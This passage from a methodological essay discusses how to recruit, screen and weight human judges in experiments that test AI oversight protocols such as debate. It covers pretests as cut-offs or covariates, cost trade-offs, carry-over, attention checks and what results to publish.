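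The test also selected mainly for recognising and handling sensitive content, which labelers found in only about 7 percent of the prompts used to train the model of their preferences. The two groups could have judged those prompts quite differently without much effect on the overall agreement rate. Since the labelers were reporting preferences, the unscreened group's higher agreement doesn't show that it judged better. Ouyang and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and wanted more work on broader groups of users.

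The researchers also divided their labelers into five groups, trained models to predict the preferences of four groups, and tested the models on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 percent for the fifth group and 72.4 percent for the groups used in training. This experiment tested whether the models could predict new labelers' preferences. It isn't evidence about screening, because it didn't compare people who had passed the screening test with people who hadn't.

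### Which overseers the result is for

An unscreened crowd may be the wrong target population. AI companies test the people they hire to rate outputs, and courts and hospitals employ qualified professionals. A protocol that fails with random Prolific workers could still work well for the staff who would use it. The study of rare orthopedic diseases left out junior physicians partly because more senior ones do most of the diagnosis.

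This is a good argument for selecting judges who resemble the real overseers, but it doesn't justify every cut-off. An employer may select for professional qualifications, availability or sensitivity to offensive text, while a researcher may select for accuracy on a ten-question test. The protocol could help these two screened groups by very different amounts.

In Los Angeles, for example, court attorneys check debt cases in which the defendant has not responded, spending about four minutes on each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant for this work with 66 law students, who had more time and resources than court staff. Students with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average legal requirement and 25.9 percent faster than students without it.

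Worledge and colleagues call the test conservative, presumably because hurried staff have more to gain from help. That is plausible, since the assistant helped most with requirements that involved a lot of searching through documents. But hurried staff may check fewer of the assistant's citations and accept more of its mistakes. The attorneys also know the work better than the students, so it is hard to predict whether the assistant would help them more or less.

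Real overseers also do the job for months. If practice removes the benefit, as it did for the fact-checkers, a one-hour study of new judges will overstate the long-term value to an organisation, even if the study recruits the right people.

### Reweighting to the target population

Researchers can correct for some of the difference between their judges and the real overseers by *reweighting*. They estimate the effect at each skill level, then average the estimates, weighting each by how common that level is among the real overseers. To find out how common each level is, they have to give the same pretest to a sample of those overseers.

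In this invented example, the researchers admitted all high scorers but only some low scorers:

| Pretest score | Effect (points) | Share of study | Share of target population | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 10% | 30% | 3.0 |
| Medium | 10 | 40% | 40% | 1.0 |
| High | 5 | 50% | 30% | 0.6 |

The study's plain average is 8 points, and the reweighted average is 0.3 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 10 points. Each low scorer now counts three times, so the result depends heavily on a few people. If the study had 200 judges, the reweighted estimate would be about as precise as one from 135 equally weighted judges.

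Reweighting also works for characteristics other than skill. Rahman and colleagues recruited equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19. To apply their results to a country where one person in five is sceptical, each sceptic would get a weight of 0.4 and everyone else 1.6.

The method assumes that study judges and overseers with the same score respond to the protocol in the same way. This assumption could fail if, for instance, the study's low scorers were unusually motivated. The method also needs some judges at every score level. If the cut-off had removed all the low scorers, their weight would be undefined, because it would be 30 percent divided by zero.

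The researchers could then still estimate an effect of about 7.9 points for the other 70 percent of the target population. The average effect for everyone would be 5.5 + 0.3x points, where x is the unknown effect on low scorers. If x is between −10 and 25 points, the average is between 2.5 and 13. The researchers could get a single number by fitting an interaction between the protocol and the pretest score and extending the line below the cut-off, but this assumes that the line stays straight where there are no data.

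If a screening test is unreliable, some weak judges pass by luck, so the experiment can still provide some evidence about them. A second pretest after admission could help identify these judges. But another short test would also measure skill poorly, so researchers would need a statistical model of both tests' errors to estimate how much weak judges benefit from the oversight method being tested.

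### Admitting a random share of those who fail

Researchers can address this more directly by admitting everyone who passes and a random sample of those who fail, then randomly assigning the judges in each group to conditions. Suppose 100 of 200 candidates pass, and the researchers also admit 25 of the 100 who fail. Each of the 25 represents four people, so the two groups count equally. If the protocol adds 7 points for those who passed and 13 for those who failed, the estimated effect for the whole pool is the average, 10 points.

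If judges' scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points within each group, as they would in the example population, the standard error is 2.4 points for the people who passed, 4.8 for those who failed, and 2.7 for the whole pool. An unscreened sample of 125 candidates would give a standard error of about 2.4, so the researchers lose little precision by keeping all the strong judges.

However, 25 people are too few to show that the effect differs between the groups, because the 6-point difference would have a standard error of 5.4 points. The researchers would need about 250 judges in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A small sample of people who failed can still reveal a very large difference, such as when a protocol helps strong judges a lot and seriously misleads weak ones.

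Random assignment within each group also keeps regression to the mean from looking like a benefit of the protocol, because the regression affects both conditions equally.

Researchers need to choose at random which of the people who failed the screening test to admit. If they admit only those who nearly passed or who ask for another chance, they will learn little about the rest. They should also record why each person failed, since someone who answered carefully but scored 60 percent may resemble a future overseer more closely than someone who made no effort. Judges shouldn't be told whether they passed until they finish, because learning that they failed could change how much they trust the AI system.

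## Screening and adjustment compared on the same budget

A pretest takes time that judges could have spent on the main task, whether researchers use the scores to exclude people or to adjust the estimate. A fair comparison therefore has to include the number of people and judgments each design needs, as well as its standard error.

### Standard errors with 200 judges

In the example population, judges' true accuracy averages 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose the pretest and the main task each have 24 questions, drawn at random for each judge from the same large bank, and each condition has 100 judges. Suppose also that debate raises every judge's accuracy by the same number of points, nobody drops out and nobody consults a chatbot. Scores vary slightly less by chance in the debate condition because accuracy is higher there, but the calculations ignore this difference.

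As calculated earlier, the standard error is 1.9 points without a pretest and 1.6 with the pretest as a covariate.

To screen, researchers test 400 people and admit the top half: everyone who scored at least 18, plus about half of those who scored 17. The true accuracy of these 200 averages 76 percent, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points. Their scores also vary slightly less by chance from one set of questions to the next, because this variation shrinks as accuracy rises above 50 percent. The variance of their final scores is 0.0054 from differences in true accuracy plus 0.0074 from chance, or 0.0128, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points. It would be 1.7 points if chance variation were as large as in the whole pool. Adding the pretest as a covariate lowers the standard error only to 1.5 points, because the cut-off has already removed most of the variation in pretest scores.

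Screening and adjustment are therefore equally precise with 200 judges in the main phase. But a team that screens has already tested 400 people. If the team keeps all 400 as judges and uses their scores as a covariate, the standard error is 1.1. The table also includes designs that divide the same number of judgments differently.

| Design | People | Judgments | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
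| 200 judges, no pretest | 200 | 4,800 | 1.9 |
| 200 judges in both conditions, no pretest | 200 | 4,800 | 1.3 |
| 200 judges, pretest as covariate | 200 | 9,600 | 1.6 |
| 400 judges, no pretest | 400 | 9,600 | 1.4 |
| Top 200 of 400 | 400 | 14,400 | 1.6 |
| Top 200 of 400, pretest also as covariate | 400 | 14,400 | 1.5 |
| 600 judges, no pretest | 600 | 14,400 | 1.1 |
| 400 judges, pretest as covariate | 400 | 19,200 | 1.1 |
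| 800 judges, no pretest | 800 | 19,200 | 1.0 |

If judgments were the only cost, researchers who keep each judge in one condition should skip the pretest and recruit more people.

### When a pretest pays for itself

The World Bank Development Impact blog post *Are we over-investing in baselines?* gives a simple version of this rule. If a baseline test costs as much as the final one, researchers can either give both tests or give only the final test to twice as many people. Doubling the sample halves the variance, so the baseline test is worthwhile only if it removes more than half of the variance. In the example population, it removes 30 percent.

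The rule changes when recruiting and training each new judge also costs money. If that cost equals the cost of c answers, a judge costs c + 24 without a pretest and c + 48 with one, and the pretest multiplies the variance by 0.70. The pretest is worth including if 0.70 × (c + 48) is less than c + 24, or c is greater than about 33. At three minutes per question, the break-even cost of recruiting and training a judge is about 100 minutes of paid time. For a ten-question pretest, it is about an hour.

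A study that recruits untrained people online will usually be below these thresholds, but one that pays to find dependable workers may be above them. At $15 an hour, 100 minutes cost $25, while Zhang and colleagues spent $42.80 to find each worker.

Carneiro, Lee and Wilhelm (2016), in *Optimal Data Collection for Randomized Control Trials*, developed a general method for this choice. It uses earlier data to find the combination of covariates and sample size that minimizes the unexplained variance divided by the number of participants, within a budget. For a study of free day care in Rio de Janeiro, it chose at most one of 36 covariates and about doubled the sample. This would have given the original precision for about 55 percent of the cost.

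A study of school grants in Senegal resembles oversight experiments more closely, because its covariates included earlier test scores. Earlier scores usually predict later ones well, but these were expensive to collect. The method dropped them, along with every other covariate, and chose a sample of 6,755 pupils instead of 762. That design would have matched the original study's precision at 43 percent of its cost. When Carneiro and colleagues required the method to keep the earlier maths test, the cost rose to between 61 and 81 percent of the original.

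Survey experiments can favour the opposite choice. Diaz and Rossiter (2025), in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design*, repeated three political science experiments and randomly varied whether participants answered extra questions beforehand. They found that the extra questions could improve precision overall even with considerably fewer participants. In one example, four extra questions lengthen a five-minute survey by a minute, so a budget for 1,000 people pays for only 833. A covariate makes up for that loss if its correlation with the outcome exceeds about 0.41.

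The 24-question pretest has a correlation of 0.55, so it could make up for losing almost 30 percent of the judges. But when recruiting is free, giving the pretest halves the number of judges the budget covers. One question about a political attitude takes seconds and can predict a later answer well, whereas one right or wrong answer to a hard question is a weak measure of a judge's skill.

Sometimes researchers can't recruit more judges at any price, for example when they need specialists. With 200 judges answering 48 questions each, the standard error is 1.7 points if all the questions are in the main task, 1.6 if they are split evenly between the pretest and the main task, and 1.5 with the best split, which is 14 pretest questions and 34 main ones. In this population, the best split has 20 more questions in the main task than in the pretest, so a pretest isn't worthwhile if judges have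 time for only 20 questions in total.

Screening becomes economical when training is long, because researchers can test candidates first and train only the best. Suppose recruiting is free and two people take the 24-question pretest for each place. Once training takes more than about seven hours, using the pretest score as both a cut-off and a covariate gives more precision for the money than admitting everyone and using the score only as a covariate. This assumes that debate helps everyone equally.

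### Serving in both conditions

Having each of the 200 judges answer 12 questions in each condition gives a precise estimate with the fewest judgments. The standard error is 1.3 points, slightly lower than when 400 judges take no pretest and each do the main task in one condition, and the design needs half as many judgments.

This holds only if nothing carries over between conditions, or if the same amount carries over in both directions. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that when half the participants start in each condition, the estimate is off by half the difference between the two average carry-over effects. Suppose debate adds 8 points, and judges who start with it learn something that raises their later scores without it by 3 points. Judges who start without debate carry nothing over. The estimated effect will then average 6.5 points. The estimate's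 typical error, counting both bias and chance, is 2.0 points, so the design no longer has an advantage over the plain comparison of 200 judges.

Testing for carry-over offers little protection. In this example, the estimated difference in carry-over has a standard error of 3.8 points, so a test would detect the 3-point difference only about one time in eight. Liu and Zhang advise against using such a test to decide whether to combine the two halves of the data. Researchers should instead explain why they expect carry-over to be equal and report how large a difference would overturn their conclusion. They can also analyse only the first half, which carry-over can't affect, but the standard error is then 2.3 points.

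The savings can be large in real data. Liu and Zhang reanalysed an experiment in which 453 people were asked about spending on both "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". Using both answers instead of only the first reduced the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033 on a three-point scale.

Evidence is mixed on whether repeated measurement biases survey experiments. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* found little or no bias across six studies. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* retested the claim with 13,163 people and found that repeated measurement consistently made effects look slightly smaller. The bias may be larger in oversight experiments, because a judge can learn a method for checking arguments during a debate and keep using it afterwards.

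### Careless workers

So far everyone in the example has tried to answer correctly. Now suppose that one person in five guesses on every two-choice question, with or without debate, and that debate adds 8 points for everyone else. The average effect falls to 6.4 points, and the standard error rises because the guessers score far below the others. The table gives the results for 200 judges in the main phase.

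| Design | Average effect | Standard error | Effect divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, no pretest | 6.4 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Everyone, pretest as covariate | 6.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Guessers replaced, no pretest | 8.0 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Guessers replaced, pretest as covariate | 8.0 | 1.6 | 5.0 |

The covariate helps more than before because a low pretest score now identifies many of the guessers. But the guessers also shrink the measured effect, and the covariate can't correct that. Without a pretest, researchers would need about 440 judges from the mixed pool to have the same chance of detecting debate's benefit as with 200 careful ones. Replacing the guessers is therefore a good use of money, unless the real overseers will include just as many careless people, in which case 6.4 is the right estimate of the effect.

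An ability test is a poor way to find guessers. A cut-off of 14 out of 24 would exclude 73 percent of them, but it would also exclude 16 percent of the careful candidates, mostly weaker judges. A short effort check, such as the bank-card task that Miyama and colleagues used, excludes fewer careful candidates.

Effort checks also misclassify people. In *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) reanalysed an experiment with 376 people on whether a university should allow a Ku Klux Klan rally. An article that emphasised public safety reduced support for the rally by 35.9 percentage points compared with one that emphasised free speech. Among people who passed all four attention checks, the reduction was 39.7 points. A statistical model that allows for errors in the checks estimated a reduction of 47.9 points among people who were actually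 paying attention. The confidence intervals overlap, and the model needs at least three checks with unrelated errors. Even so, the result suggests that inattention can make a measured effect considerably smaller, and that dropping people who fail the checks doesn't necessarily correct this.

A strict rule can also exclude people who understood. In another experiment that Nakamura and Imai reanalysed, people read tips for spotting false news and answered three comprehension questions. Only 66 percent answered all three correctly the first time, but by the model's estimate, 84 percent had taken in the advice.

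Allowing one failure in three checks is sensible. Suppose an attentive person passes each check 90 percent of the time and a careless one 30 percent, independently of their other results. Requiring all three passes would exclude 27 percent of the attentive people. Requiring two would exclude only 3 percent of them and still remove 78 percent of the careless ones.

### Effects that depend on skill

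If debate's benefit grows or shrinks by 0.5 points per point of skill, admitting only the top half of the pool moves the estimate about 3 points from the pool's average benefit, as in the earlier example. That shift is nearly twice the screened study's standard error.

A much weaker relationship is enough to cancel the gain in precision. If the benefit changes by more than about 0.2 points per point of skill, the screened study's estimate will typically be further from the pool's true average than the estimate from a study of 200 people with no pretest. The averages Berger and colleagues reported for AI advice imply a change of about 0.3 points. When the pool is the target population, this case favours admitting everyone and adjusting for the covariate.

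Screening also makes it harder to see how the benefit changes with skill. If researchers admit everyone, they can estimate this using Lin's regression with an interaction for pretest score. If the true change is 0.5 points per point of skill, they would detect it about two times in three with 200 unscreened judges, but only about one time in four with 200 judges from the top half, because those judges' scores vary less.

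Screening is more useful for finding out whether a protocol can help anyone. If debate adds 5 points on average and its benefit grows by 0.5 points per point of skill, the top half of judges will gain about 8 points, which a small study is more likely to detect. But if the benefit shrinks with skill at the same rate, the top half will gain only about 2 points, and researchers may wrongly abandon a protocol that works for most people. Screening is also appropriate when the real overseers will have passed a similar test.

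### Tests that predict poorly

In the example, adjusting for a covariate as weak as the numeracy test that Recchia and colleagues gave their judges would reduce the standard error only from 1.91 to 1.85 points. Admitting only the top half of scorers on the same test would have about the same effect, but researchers would have to test 400 people and turn away 200, many of them good judges.

Adding 13 judges to the original 200 would improve precision as much as adjusting for the weak covariate. If each new judge works for 72 minutes, their total time is less than that of giving the original 200 a five-minute test. A longer test isn't worth giving unless recruiting or training judges is expensive.

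Researchers often don't know beforehand how well a test will predict the outcome. They can find out in a pilot or, like Carneiro and colleagues, use data from an earlier study of similar people. A test that predicts poorly wastes some time whether it is used as a covariate or a cut-off, but using it as a cut-off also changes who is in the study.

Combining a light filter for effort with a covariate for ability is often a reasonable compromise. Before assigning judges to conditions, researchers could give three brief effort checks, exclude people who fail at least two, and give everyone else a pretest of 10 to 14 questions, using the score as the covariate. The filter removes people who would dilute the effect, while the covariate accounts for differences in skill without excluding weaker judges. If recruiting is cheap and the judges need no training, researchers can keep the filter and drop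 the pretest, unless they need results by skill level.

### What to publish

Readers can't tell how selection affected a result from a sentence saying that the researchers recruited "qualified" judges. They need the following figures:

- *The number of people at each stage*, from those who opened the study to those in the analysis, with the reason for each loss. Losses after assignment should be listed by condition. *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (2026), an experiment on perceptions of congresswomen, provides a good model. Its table starts with 3,866 rows of raw data and removes 2 test entries, 18 people who left before assignment and 1 duplicate, leaving 3,845. It also records that 3,838 of these passed an audio check at the first attempt and 7 at the second.
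- *The test itself*, including its length, time limit, number of permitted attempts and timing. If publishing the questions would spoil them for later studies, researchers can publish a few examples and describe how they chose the rest.
- *The cut-off*, when the researchers set it, and the distribution of scores among everyone who took the test. A cut-off of 80 percent could admit nearly everyone from one pool and hardly anyone from another.
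- *The correlation between test score and accuracy in the main task*, separately for each condition. Researchers who screened should add the standard deviation of test scores before and after selection. In the example population, the correlation is 0.55 among all judges but only 0.33 among the top half, so a low figure from a screened panel doesn't prove that the test was bad.
- *The results by skill level*, with the number of judges, the accuracy in each condition and a confidence interval for the effect at each level. These belong in the paper even when the differences aren't significant, because readers need them to reweight the result for their own overseers, and several small studies together may reveal a pattern that none could detect alone. If the researchers admitted some people who failed the test, their results should appear separately.
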